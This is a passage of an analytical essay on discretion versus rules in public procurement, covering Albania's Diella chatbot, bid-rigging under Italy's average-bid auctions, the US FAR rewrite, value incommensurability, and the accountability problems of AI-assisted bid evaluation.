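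A consistent method can still be biased. Kahneman and colleagues use the standard statistical result that the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. A formula that always overrates a certain kind of bid by 10 points has an average squared error of 100. An unbiased panel whose marks have a standard deviation of 12 does worse, with an error of 144. If the authority averages the marks of three such panels working independently, the error falls to 48, which is lower than the formula's. Noise is therefore a good reason to change how officials mark bids, but a machine is only one remedy. Another is averaging independent judgements, which Kahneman and colleagues recommend.

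### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has gone further than any other in promising to take officials out of contract awards. In January 2025 it launched Diella, a chatbot that helps citizens use the e-Albania public services website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister. The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* reported that Diella was to make all decisions on public tenders, and Tirana Times (2025) reported Rama's claim that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

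Diella is not legally a minister. The president's decree of 15 September 2025 left it off the list of cabinet members and made Rama responsible for its "establishment and functioning", as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported. Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. A month after the announcement, DW found that Diella was a chatbot that gave simple answers, and found no evidence that it made any decisions.

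Rama then narrowed the promise. At an event marking 30 years of public procurement in Albania, he said that a very high percentage of the process would not involve humans, but that the relevant committees would always take the final decision, according to Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*. In 2026 he announced that experts had drafted 450 pages of technical specifications and that the World Bank had no objection to them. According to the government transcript, the Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, he expects the system to gather bidders' documents from more than 40 public registries, so that firms no longer collect certificates and officials can no longer tamper with them. It would also take over drafting specifications, calculating price ceilings, and reviewing and evaluating bids.

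AKSHI, the state information agency that built Diella, has described a more modest role for the system. DESIblitz, quoting the agency's director of AI, reported that it would help officials with terms of reference, eligibility criteria, price ceilings and document checks, a list that does not include evaluating bids. A human expert would sign off each recommendation.

In September 2026 the head of the Public Procurement Agency said that the project was still in development, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). Two months later Rama said that the government was ready to start building, in a speech that the Media and Information Agency published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported that he conceded that, contrary to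 what the government had first said, anyone with concerns could check the process by hand.

| Function | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Answering citizens' questions on e-Albania | In use |
| Gathering bidders' documents from registries | Planned |
| Drafting specifications and calculating price ceilings | Planned |
| Reviewing and evaluating bids | Planned |
| Deciding who wins | Announced in September 2025; the government now says that people will decide |

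Diella therefore provides no evidence yet on whether a machine that awards contracts reduces corruption. The government does have a figure for an older kind of rule. Rama said in November that procedures negotiated directly, without prior notice, fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If the figure is right, officials lost much of their freedom to choose suppliers before any AI system took part, though the figure doesn't show that the competitions replacing those deals were honest.

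Prosecutors accuse AKSHI's former director and her deputy of rigging the agency's own tenders for a criminal group. Courts have not ruled on the accusations, and by August 2026 prosecutors had charged four people but indicted none, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and ABC Color reported no sign that anyone had misused the chatbot.

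Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reported that prosecutors suspect the two officials of favouring certain companies through unlawfully set tender criteria. A machine that applied such criteria perfectly would still have picked the favoured companies.

Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, adds that if corrupt officials made some past awards, a model trained on those awards will prefer the same suppliers and make the preference look objective. Brojka recommends removing suspect tenders from the training data, but this helps only with corruption that someone has already noticed. Brojka also finds the claim that AI will reduce corruption unsubstantiated. Amendments to the procurement law in 2024 allow AI in tasks such as drafting tender documents and monitoring contracts, but do not specify which institution is liable when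 it goes wrong. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would answer for Diella's decisions. Until someone is answerable for them, the reform reduces both discretion and accountability, which have opposite effects on corruption in Klitgaard's formula.

### How Italian builders steered an average

Even a rule written in good faith that leaves officials no discretion can fail, because bidders study it. Until 2006, Italy required authorities to award most smaller public works by a formula based on the average bid. Legislators wanted to exclude firms that offered impossibly low prices and then abandoned the work or demanded more money, without letting officials decide which prices were impossible.

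Firms offered percentage discounts from a ceiling price. The authority set aside the highest and lowest tenth of the discounts and averaged the rest. It then averaged the discounts above that average to get a threshold. The firm with the highest discount below the threshold won.

Suppose ten unconnected firms offer discounts of 10, 11, 11.5, 12, 12.4, 12.6, 13, 13.5, 14 and 15%. The firm offering 13% wins. On a job with a ceiling of 1 million euros, the authority pays 870,000 and turns away a firm that would have done it for 850,000. Low costs don't help a firm much in this auction, because it has to guess what the others will offer.

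A builder who controls several firms doesn't have to guess. Suppose ten linked firms join the auction, nine offering 18% and one offering 17%.

| | Ten unconnected firms | With ten linked firms added |
|---|---|---|
| Average after trimming | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| Threshold | 13.3% | 17.9% |
| Winning discount | 13% | 17% |

The nine high offers pull the threshold up to just below 18%, which disqualifies all nine and leaves the tenth firm as the winner. None of the unconnected firms could have prevented this by slightly changing its bid. The authority pays less than before in this example, so the damage does not necessarily show in the price. But the contract goes to whoever controls the most firms, and a capable builder without a network has to find one or leave the market.

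In *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, Conley and Decarolis (2016) built two statistical tests for coordination in real auctions of this kind. One checks whether certain firms enter the same auctions more often than chance would explain. The other checks whether their bids together move the average more than the bids of a random group of the same size would. The tests performed well on auctions in Turin, where a criminal case had already identified the firms working together. Conley and Decarolis then found signs of coordination in a larger set of auctions where coordination was suspected but no court had established it.

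### A better rule, and who writes it

Supporters of binding rules reply that Italy had a bad rule, and that the same builders could have bribed officials who had more discretion. Under a lowest-price rule, the nine supporting bids would not help, because a firm can win only by undercutting everyone else. Firms could still collude by agreeing to bid high, but they would need every serious rival to cooperate, whereas a group can steer an average once it has enough members.

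Decarolis (2014), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening*, examined what happened when Italian authorities switched from the average rule to the lowest price. Winning prices fell, but cost overruns and delays got worse. The legislators' fear of unrealistically cheap bids was therefore reasonable, although their remedy was poor. An authority can investigate such bids, which brings back an official's judgement, or demand a performance bond, under which an insurer pays if the contractor fails. Insurers then have to decide which contractors are sound, and they lose their own money if they choose badly. Italy's 2016 procurement code required authorities that still excluded extreme bids automatically to draw one of five calculation methods by lot during the tender, so that bidders could not aim at a known threshold. The draw makes steering the result less certain, but a builder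 who controls several firms still has more influence over it.

The reply works best where the buyer can describe the job completely and check the result, as with resurfacing a road. For other contracts, econometric studies have compared the results officials get with more and less freedom. Even for roads, somebody has to write the better rule, and an engineer can set the ceiling price too high or a department can demand experience that only one firm has.

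Making these choices earlier lets suppliers read the criteria and object before anyone knows who will win. This protection is weaker when the criteria closely fit one firm, because other firms may not bother to bid, which leaves no losing bidder to complain.

A corrupt official in one ministry can sell that ministry's contracts, but someone who can alter a national evaluation system might sell contracts across the whole government. Albania has already moved tenders out of its ministries to a single Central Purchasing Operator. In Klitgaard's terms, this increases monopoly to reduce discretion. It also gives auditors one system to watch instead of dozens of tender committees, which is an improvement if they can inspect the code, see who changed it and rerun old awards. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* noted that the Albanian government had not disclosed how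 its software would work. Rama has offered to let losing bidders check every page by hand, which would allow them to verify that a certificate was genuine. They would also need the criteria and the scoring code to find out why their bid got 31 points and not 41.

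## The case for giving officials discretion

A rule that prevents favoritism can also stop an honest official from avoiding a bad supplier. Suppose a firm delivered a ministry's last computer system a year late, and now submits the lowest bid for the next one. If officials may compare only the new bids, they have to hire the firm again.

### What officials know about their suppliers

Steven Kelman, then a professor of public management at Harvard, examined this problem in *Procurement and Public Management* (1990), using the US government's purchases of computer systems. Federal buyers at the time usually ignored how a supplier had performed on earlier contracts, although no law or regulation required them to. Kelman explains in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that the practice arose from fears that credit for good work would give existing suppliers an unfair advantage, and that officials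 could use subjective assessments to help a favoured supplier.

A firm that promised a system in 12 months and took 20 therefore did no worse in the next competition than one that promised 18 and delivered on time. Kelman found that suppliers chronically overpromised, and that they performed worse and left customers less satisfied than on comparable private contracts. Agencies differ from companies in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from ignoring past performance. Some officials also found informal ways to consider a supplier's record, so a strictly enforced ban might have done more damage.

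Kelman objects to rules that exist mainly to prevent abuse, which he says "generated everyday error to avoid occasional abuse". US agencies, for example, had to reject a bid that arrived five minutes late, in case the bidder had used the time to learn a rival's price. The rule also excluded a firm whose computers had crashed, even if it had made the best offer. Kelman still thinks an aircraft mechanic should follow the maintenance manual, because it records what others have learned about which parts wear out.

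They also led to more rules. To buy cookie mix from the lowest bidder, the Defense Department had to specify exactly what it wanted. Each time a supplier found a way to cut corners, officials added a requirement that made sense to the person who wrote it. Eventually, though nobody had intended it, ordinary food companies could not meet the specification without changing their products, so they stopped bidding. The remaining bidders sold only to the government and generally had high costs.

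### When the contract cannot describe what the buyer wants

In Che's scoring auction, the buyer can write the promised quality into the contract. *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025) considers the opposite case, in which the buyer cannot observe quality when it signs and cannot prove it in court afterwards. For example, a city may discover in ten years that a traffic forecast was wrong, but the error alone would not prove that the work was poor, because even careful forecasts are sometimes wrong.

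Suppose two consulting firms want the job, and each is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful study costs 100 to produce and is worth 160 to the city. A careless one costs 60 and is worth 70, and the city cannot tell them apart. The city could hold an auction in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the other firm's price, so that each firm does best by bidding its cost. It could instead pick one firm at random and offer it 100.

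| | Auction | Offer of 100 to one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a careful study | 25% | 50% |
| Average price | 90 | 100 |
| Average value to the city | 92.5 | 115 |
| City's average gain | 2.5 | 15 |

A careless firm always underbids a careful one, so the auction produces a careful study only if both firms are careful. The city saves 10 on the price but loses 22.5 in value.

Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, analysed this problem where sellers know their own quality but the buyer does not. They found that auctions are frequently inefficient. The buyer often does best by making each supplier a take-it-or-leave-it offer in turn. This result depends on better work costing more to produce, and on the buyer valuing the improvement at more than the extra cost. If experienced firms did better work at lower cost, they would win an auction.

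This is an argument against price competition but not yet for discretion, because the city in the example knows nothing about either firm. *Optimal Procurement Design* shows that a "bid-restricted auction", which limits the prices firms may bid, can be the best method. An official could run one without using any judgement. Discretion helps when the official has information that the contract cannot use. If she knows from an earlier project that one of the firms is careful, she can offer it 100, and the city gains 60 instead of 15.

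Her freedom to use that knowledge can also change how firms behave. Suppose a firm can save 40 by doing a careless study instead of a careful one. If the city ignores past work, the firm keeps the 40. But if careless work would lose it a later contract worth more than 40 in profit, the firm will do the careful study. The city doesn't have to prove anything in court, but its officials must notice the poor work and be free to act on it.

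Buildings pose a further difficulty because the design is often incomplete when the owner hires a builder. Suppose a builder notices that the drawings for a laboratory leave out necessary ventilation. In an auction, the builder can bid low, say nothing, and charge heavily for the change once the owner has no alternative. In a negotiation, it can win the owner's confidence by pointing out the mistake while it is still cheap to fix. Kelman describes a similar problem in federal procurement. Once a competition was under way, a rule allowed officials to meet bidders only as a group, and firms kept quiet because their rivals were listening.

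*Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examines building contracts that private owners awarded in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. The owners negotiated almost half of the contracts. The analysis suggests that auctions may perform poorly when a project is complex, the design is incomplete, or few bidders are available. Because the owners were spending their own money, their choices are some evidence that negotiation is worthwhile. But the study compares how owners chose their builders and does not measure whether negotiation produced better buildings. Public officials, unlike private owners, also do not bear the cost themselves when they overpay a friend.

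Asker and Cantillon found that scoring auctions do better than bargaining, but their model assumes that the buyer can write quality into the contract. That assumption is reasonable for highway repairs, where the state can count the days the work takes, but less so for a laboratory that the owner has only half designed.

### From the 1990s reforms to the 2026 proposals

Kelman had a chance to try out his ideas in 1993, when he went on leave from Harvard to run the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, as he recalled in Nextgov's *'Reinventing government,' 25 years later* (2017). Officials from 23 agencies signed pledges to consider past performance, according to GCN's *Steve Kelman* (2007). Under a new principle in the federal regulation, staff could assume a practice was allowed if it served the government's interests and no law or regulation addressed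 or prohibited it.

The government also let far more employees buy small items directly, with a government credit card. The number of cards grew from about 50,000 in 1993 to 780,000 in 2000. Kelman cites a 1996 audit that found relatively few examples of abuse. This is encouraging, but most of these purchases were below $2,500, and a supplier has much less reason to bribe an official over printer paper than over a defence contract.

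The current rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) goes further in the same direction. When OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first proposals in June 2026, it quoted the current head of Kelman's old office, who wants to judge purchasing by speed, competition and value instead of by how well people handle paperwork. In September the FAR Council proposed changes to Part 15, which covers negotiated purchases, and National Law Review (2026) describes the main ones.

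| | Older rule | September 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Late bids | Reject, with narrow exceptions | Official may accept if this serves the government and causes no undue delay |
| Competitive range, the shortlist for talks | All the most highly rated bids | Bids best suited for further negotiation |
| Talks with the shortlist | "Discussions" | "Negotiations", with extra rounds for some bidders if the official wishes |
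| Deficiency in a bid | A material failure, or weaknesses that together make the risk unacceptable | Failure to meet a material term, such as price or delivery |

The change to the shortlist may matter most. Under the older wording, an official whose scores put a bid fifth would struggle to explain why it belonged on a list of the best-rated bids. The new wording would let her keep it if the technical idea was good and she expected to get the price down.

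The proposal also formally recognises awarding the contract to the bid with the highest technical rating, provided its price is fair and reasonable. This method removes one use of discretion but makes the quality ranking decisive. If the best bid costs 10 million dollars and a nearly identical one costs 7 million, the 10 million dollar bid wins as long as its price is reasonable.

Other parts of the rewrite restrict officials. If a suitable "required use" government-wide contract exists, an agency must buy through it, and the head of the contracting activity has to approve exceptions, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) adds that officials would need a written justification for anything other than a fixed-price contract and, above certain amounts, the agency head's approval. This preference for fixed prices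 fits poorly with the argument for negotiating complex projects. A fixed price is hard to keep when the design is incomplete, because each change has to be renegotiated with a supplier that no longer faces competition.

The Council took comments until 19 October 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. Some of the changes, including the move from discussions to negotiations, already apply through the model text that agencies adopted earlier.

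### Freedom to favour

The main objection to giving officials discretion is that they can use it to help their friends. In the consulting example, an honest official who knows a careful firm gains 60 for the city, and a corrupt one who pays 100 to a careless cousin loses it 30. Offering the job to a random firm gains 15, so discretion does better only if more than half of officials use it honestly. These numbers are invented, but whether discretion does better always depends on how common corruption is. Kelman concedes that the case for rules regains its force where abuse is normal, so his argument about Washington may not apply to a government in which bribery is routine.

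Honest officials can cause harm too. They may prefer suppliers they know, which makes it hard for a new firm to build a record, or rely on a negative report that is wrong. According to *The View from Washington on the Eve of Procurement Reform*, the Defense Department's head of procurement policy warned in 1992 that a central database of past performance could shut firms out of government work without any formal process. The 2026 proposal makes this worry more serious because a bidder could answer a negative report only if the official chose to ask for clarification. A firm might therefore lose a contract over a complaint it never had a chance to rebut.

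Discretion also makes decisions less consistent. The law firm Womble Bond Dickinson notes in *FAR Council Launches “Revolutionary” Overhaul* (National Law Review, 2026) that the federal government has tens of thousands of acquisition staff and that many experienced ones are leaving. One official might accept a bid that arrives an hour late and another might reject it, leaving the losing firm with no clear rule to cite.

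Defenders of discretion reply that governments should punish bribery through the criminal law, judge officials by their results, and make them publish their reasons. Judging officials by results is hard. A bridge may open six years after the award, when the official has moved to another job. Looking back on the 1990s reforms, Kelman (2017) wrote that the culture had shifted from compliance to performance, but that it was hard to say the system's performance had improved, partly because the management of contracts after award had got worse. If he found it hard to tell after almost 25 years, a supervisor will struggle to judge one official on one award. Econometric studies have a better chance because they compare many contracts.

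Publishing reasons is more practical, but the American proposals are mixed on this. Losing bidders would get a redacted copy of the award decision in certain protests filed with the agency itself, but the public might learn less. According to National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), agencies would no longer have to announce significant awards. They would still post award notices on the government's contracting website, but these usually contain less detail.

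### Software that informs and software that ranks

Supporters of discretion favour software that gives officials more information about their suppliers. An official could use a language model to summarise 200 reports on a builder's past projects, and learn that the builder finished most of them late but fixed defects without argument. A price model could show her that a bid is 15% above the price of similar contracts before she starts to negotiate. In the 1980s a buyer might have needed weeks to collect that information, and custom would have discouraged her from using it.

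Software that fixes the ranking, by contrast, would bring back the problem that Kelman described. He uses "objectification" to mean the preference for reasons that officials can state without relying on judgement, ideally as numbers. A program that ranks bids by published criteria will ignore whatever the criteria leave out, such as whether a firm has just lost its best engineers. And if officials are going to negotiate price and design, a ranking of the opening offers may be a poor predictor of which firm will make the best final offer.

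Assessing past performance does not always require judgement, however. In 1992 the Defense Logistics Agency proposed a rating that would give suppliers credit for punctual delivery and defect-free products, which buyers could weigh against a somewhat higher price. A scoring formula could easily do this weighing, so for routine supplies Kelman's best example partly supports a better formula. The case for discretion is stronger for things an official learns by working with a firm, such as whether it admits mistakes early.

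Calling a ranking advisory is not enough to protect officials' discretion either. Kelman observed that fear of legal challenges kept officials from trying methods that no rule specifically approved, even when no rule prohibited them. A software ranking could have a similar effect. An official who chooses the third-ranked bid has to explain why, and the top-ranked bidder can cite the ranking against her in a protest. She avoids that risk by accepting the ranking. Agencies that want to preserve her judgement could have the software report on each bid separately without a total score, or show her its ranking only after she has recorded her own.

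## The case that awards need human judgement

An official who remembers how a builder behaved on its last project knows something that a formula leaves out, although a good enough database could supply that information. Some critics think a person should make the award even with such a database. They argue that price and social goals may have no common scale, that politicians may have left the balance between them open on purpose, and that a losing bidder deserves reasons from someone who can defend them.

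### Two bids for school meals

Suppose a council is choosing a firm to cook its school meals. Bid A costs 4.0 million euros a year and would employ 20 local people. Bid B costs 4.4 million and would employ 60. The officials have read both bids carefully and cannot say that either is better. Yet the bids are not equally good. If they were, any small improvement to A would make it the winner. But if the firm behind A cut its price by 10,000 euros, everyone would agree that the new offer was better than the old one, and the officials still couldn't say that it was better than B.

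Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they call options like A and B *incommensurable*. In the best-known version, someone compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career would not settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes this example from Joseph Raz (1986). Howard Raiffa, who later co-wrote the standard text on weighted value functions, gave an early version about preferences.

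A weighted score cannot reproduce the officials' view, because no single value for a local job makes B neither better nor worse than A and also no worse than A+. If the council values a local job at 10,000 euros a year, A and B tie, and A+ beats them both. If it values a job at 10,300 euros, B beats both A and A+.

Raz also thought that some values depend on people refusing to compare them with money. Most people would be offended by an offer of a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thought that a person who would consider the offer is not irrational but is incapable of that kind of companionship. Public contracts contain few values like this. California puts a daily price on road delays, and people can do that and still care about commuters. Where a price would be offensive, such as a discount for skipping background checks on staff in a children's home, a council can make the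 checks compulsory and leave them out of the score.

Elizabeth Anderson argues that comparing the overall value of two goods makes sense only if it serves a practical purpose. A woman who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ask what she owes to each of them, and would gain nothing by working out which was worth more. Ruth Chang replies that people sometimes do have to compare such goods, and a council choosing between two bids for a contract is in that position. Anderson's example is still useful in procurement. If the council owes children with allergies a meal they can safely eat, it should require that meal of every bidder instead of awarding points for it.

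Chang herself thinks A and B can be compared, but that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only possible results. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues for a fourth, which she calls being "on a par". Applied to the two bids, her argument starts by removing local jobs from B one at a time until it offers only 20. B is then clearly worse than A, because it costs 400,000 euros more for the same number of jobs, so the two bids are comparable. Chang thinks that a small change in a single respect, such as adding back one job, cannot make comparable options incomparable. If she is right, the bids stay comparable as the jobs are added back one by one, all the way up to 60.

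This resembles an old puzzle about baldness. Losing one hair never makes a man bald, yet a man who loses them all is bald. The puzzle arises because "bald" is vague, and John Broome thinks "better" is vague in the same way. On his view, A is better than B, worse than B or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. He relies on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that A is better than B, and not false that B is better than A, then B is better. Erik Carlson doubts this principle in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). Elson defends the vagueness view without it in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, and Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule vagueness out. A third possibility is that the officials don't know enough about the bids.

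How the council should respond depends on which explanation is correct. If the officials lack information, they can find out how long the local jobs last and who gets them. If "better" is vague, the council can draw a line, much as the law makes people adults at 18. If the bids are on a par, it can commit itself to one of them, and Chang thinks this creates a new reason to choose that bid. More data would help only if the officials lack information. In the other two cases, no one can calculate the correct value of a local job, so someone has to choose a value.

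### What an award reveals

Decision analysts reply that the council will put a value on local jobs whatever philosophers conclude. If it picks B, it pays 400,000 euros for 40 extra jobs, which implies a value of at least 10,000 euros each. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that anyone had that value in mind. If the officials had tossed a coin to decide, heads would imply that a job is worth at least 10,000 euros and tails that it is worth at most 10,000, although their opinions would be the same either way. Software that inferred weights from past awards would treat such results as evidence of what the council wants.

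The reply is more convincing when a council awards several contracts. Suppose it pays 400,000 euros for the 40 jobs in school meals, and in the same month turns down 40 similar jobs in school cleaning that would have cost 320,000. Either decision could be reasonable by itself, but together they waste 80,000 euros, because the council could have bought the cleaning jobs instead.

Philosophers worry about a similar case in which someone switches back and forth between law and music, with a justification for each switch, and ends up worse off. Broome answers that she should stick to her earlier choice unless she is willing to disown it. A council makes its choices through many officials, who may not know what their colleagues decided last week, so it can stick to a choice only by writing it down. Even if jobs and money have no common scale, a council therefore has a good reason to publish an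 exchange rate between them, though it should not claim to have discovered that rate.

The council could also publish a range. If its members agree that a local job is worth between 6,000 and 15,000 euros a year, B's 40 extra jobs are worth between 240,000 and 600,000 euros. Software could then award the contract to A if A costs less than 3.8 million euros, award it to B if A costs more than 4.16 million, and leave the decision to the official if A's price falls in between. This fits an analysis by Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one.

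Giving each bid a range of total values and treating overlapping ranges as a draw would work less well than using a range of exchange rates. The value ranges for A and A+ would overlap, so the two would draw even though A+ is the same bid at a lower price. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang proves mathematically that intervals of value cannot represent parity. With a range of exchange rates, A+ beats A at every rate, as it should. The drawback is that an official can favour a friend whenever a bid falls inside the range, so a council that fears corruption may prefer a single figure.

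### Goals that politicians leave vague

Elected politicians often have good reasons to avoid deciding how much one policy objective is worth relative to another, even if they seem the obvious people to do it. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom observed that people can agree on a policy even when they disagree about its purpose. Liberals in the US Congress supported wider old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to reduce union demands for private pensions. They might have passed nothing if they had first had to rank those aims.

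The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an *incompletely theorised agreement* when people accept a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. People can also agree on a general principle and leave open what it requires. Suppose the council votes unanimously for contracts that "support the local economy". Half its members want jobs for unemployed residents and half want orders for small local firms. If bid B comes from a small local firm, both groups will be happy with it. In the next competition, a large firm offers 50 local jobs and a small one offers 10. An official who has given 15 points to jobs and 5 to small firms has settled a dispute that the council deliberately left open.

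Almeida (2026), in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, argues that choosing which grant projects to fund helps set the direction of policy, so evaluation does more than measure the quality of applications. Almeida therefore distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it. This distinction is less helpful for the council's problem, because the official who chose 15 and 5 points made policy without any AI. The objection applies equally to published human scoring and to an official who picks the winner at her discretion, since she also has to decide between jobs and small firms.

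The best reply is that councillors can argue about a weight they can see. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) gives a legal version of this reply. The US Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" when it hands power to an agency, and courts have accepted principles as broad as acting in the public interest. People have to write a machine-learning system's objective function, which states precisely what the system should maximise. Coglianese and Lehr conclude that a law authorising such a system would easily meet the requirement for an intelligible principle. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) suggests that algorithms might even be more faithful agents of democratic institutions.

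Even a clear objective can be set by the wrong person. Coglianese and Lehr's argument is strongest when Congress itself authorises the algorithm, because Congress then has reason to state the algorithm's goal. They treat separately the case where an agency adopts an algorithm on its own initiative, which they consider perhaps more likely. An algorithm also needs a precise instruction to carry out faithfully, and no program can follow "support the local economy" until someone specifies what that means.

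In *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, Ponce Solé (2024) sums up the democratic demand as "No Automation Without Representation". He wants parliament to pass a framework law on when and how public bodies may automate decisions, without requiring it to approve every system. Under such a law, every elected politician could still overlook the 15 and 5 points. To prevent that, the council would have to vote on the points, at least for large contracts.

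Such a vote might lead the council to drop the goal altogether because its members cannot agree on what it is worth. Lindblom thought that people who cannot rank their values in the abstract can often choose between concrete options, and an analyst who asks members about swings is asking them to make that kind of choice. But a member who can say what a local job is worth may still refuse to accept her colleague's figure. If the council avoids the vote, however, an official has to settle the dispute for it, and its members may never find out how.

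Officials may want numbers even when politicians do not. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences, came to rely on strict cost-benefit calculations to defend its projects against attacks from railways, electricity companies and rival agencies. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, could rely more openly on their own judgement. If Porter is right, a detailed scoring formula may be a sign that officials expect a lawsuit, not that they can measure the goal. Numbers still help outsiders, because a foreign bidder that has never met a council's officials can check their arithmetic but has little reason to trust their judgement.

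### Someone who can answer for the award

Checking the arithmetic does not catch unsound marks, and software may now produce the marks as well. In *Abdicated Judgment*, Tillipman imagines a US source selection authority who is short of staff and close to a deadline. An AI assistant rates the proposals, writes up their strengths and weaknesses, and recommends a winner in a fifty-page report. The official finds no apparent errors and adopts the report as her decision. When a losing bidder challenges the award, the official can repeat the tool's ratings but can't explain why the winner's technical advantages were worth its price. The vendor controls the information about how the tool works, and the licence may prevent the agency from getting that information.

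Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this problem the "documentation paradox". The agency ends up with a longer but less meaningful file. Its tables and ratings look precise, although no person has decided which differences between the proposals matter. The official could avoid this by writing her own comparison of the bids, but she used the tool because she didn't have time to write one.

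An obvious objection is that senior officials have always signed reports by other people, and American courts do not expect them to repeat the whole evaluation. Tillipman answers that an official can call in a human evaluator, ask why he marked down a staffing plan, and tell him to think again. With a vendor's tool she may have neither the contractual right nor the technical knowledge to do this. Much of the argument therefore depends on how the agency buys and uses the software. Tillipman sets four conditions for its output:

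- It should give reasons that people can read.
- It should follow the criteria in the tender documents.
- It should link its conclusions to what the proposals contain.
- It should let evaluators question, revise, add to or reject it, in a way that goes beyond cosmetic editing.

A mark of "22 out of 40, weak staffing plan" fails the first three. A tool would do better to report that bid A assigns two cooks to 900 pupils, cite the page, and point to the requirement to serve everyone within 45 minutes. The official could then check the page and disagree. But the tool cannot ensure that she considers disagreeing, and an unedited report looks the same whether she studied it or not. Tillipman therefore still expects her to compare the bids herself and decide whether the better one is worth the extra cost.

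Coglianese and Lehr think administrative law requires less. In their view, an agency can give adequate reasons by disclosing what its algorithm maximises, how it does so and which data it uses. Analysts can explain the mathematics even when they cannot say in ordinary language why a particular input led to a particular result. Courts usually defer to agencies on complex models, and officials keep control because they can reject the output or switch the system off.

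That defence works well for a model that predicts which builders will finish late, because the agency can check its predictions, but less well for a language model that marks the "quality of the proposed approach". The developer chose that model's training objective, usually without any particular tender in mind, so disclosing it would not explain why a bidder got 22 points. Coglianese and Lehr also accept that a contractor's methods might remain a trade secret, which is the difficulty Tillipman's official faces.

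People do not always give reliable reasons either. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point to well-documented errors and biases in human decisions, and an official may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with her choice. Her explanation is still useful, because a court can compare it with the bids and her superiors can ask her to apply the same standard next time. If she only passes on a program's output, nobody has committed to a standard. Ponce Solé cites the legal scholar McCann's related warning that officials will be tempted to hide behind the machine.

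The demand that authorities give reasons for their decisions is a much stronger objection to fully automated awards than to published scoring. Helsinki's formula for route 62 largely meets this demand, because officials could explain the points and any bidder could check the total. A human panel that awards 22 points with a one-line comment does not meet it, so an authority that bans AI marking may still owe its bidders better explanations.

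### The reserve of humanity

Spanish lawyers use the term *reserva de humanidad*, or reserve of humanity, for leaving some decisions to people and excluding AI from areas where its use would be inappropriate. Ponce Solé first heard the phrase from his colleague Silvia Díez and brought it into the Spanish debate on AI in 2019. He compares it with the rule that only career civil servants may exercise certain public powers, because their secure jobs protect them from pressure. He would let officials use AI to support discretionary decisions, but would not let AI take those decisions by itself.

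Pedraza Córdoba, in *Reserva de humanidad y administraciones públicas*, uses the phrase more strictly, for decisions that officials make without such systems. A tool that met all four of Tillipman's conditions would be acceptable under Ponce Solé's version but not under Pedraza Córdoba's. Osborne Clarke's *AI and public procurement in Spain* (2025) applies the milder version to contract awards, allowing technology to assist but requiring the contracting body to decide wherever the law calls for assessment and responsibility.

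German law allows fully automated administrative acts only where a statute permits them and the official has no discretion, and Catalan law has a similar limit. Spain's national charter of digital rights reserves discretionary decisions to people unless other rules provide for automation with safeguards, but the charter is not binding. Cerrillo Martínez (2026) writes in *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente* that AI in public administration still lacks specific regulation.

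Ponce Solé's first reason for the reserve is that machines lack empathy and so cannot properly consider a person's circumstances. This matters a great deal when an official decides whether to evict a family. Even Coglianese and Lehr (2017), who favour automation, want officials to keep ways of engaging empathically with the public. Most bidders, though, are companies, and an official who feels for a struggling local firm may be unfair to its rivals. Ponce Solé replies that empathy means understanding several points of view and therefore helps people to be impartial. In a school meals contract, officials may most need to understand the children's point of view.

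He also argues that machines cannot make *abductive inferences*, guesses at the best explanation of some odd facts. For example, an official who finds the same spelling mistake in two bids might guess that one person wrote both. Ponce Solé was writing about the technology of 2023, which he did not expect to change soon. Osborne Clarke describes generative AI that can already search bids for copied passages and similar styles. Finding a match is only part of explaining it, but a legal rule based on what software cannot do may not last long. The duties to hear the people affected and give them reasons are a firmer basis for the reserve.

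Other Spanish scholars see no objection in principle to automating discretionary decisions. Ponce Solé quotes Gamero, who argues that authorities have discretion so that they can adapt to circumstances, and that designing a suitable algorithm can be a way to do so. Helsinki used its discretion in much the same way when it wrote the formula for route 62.

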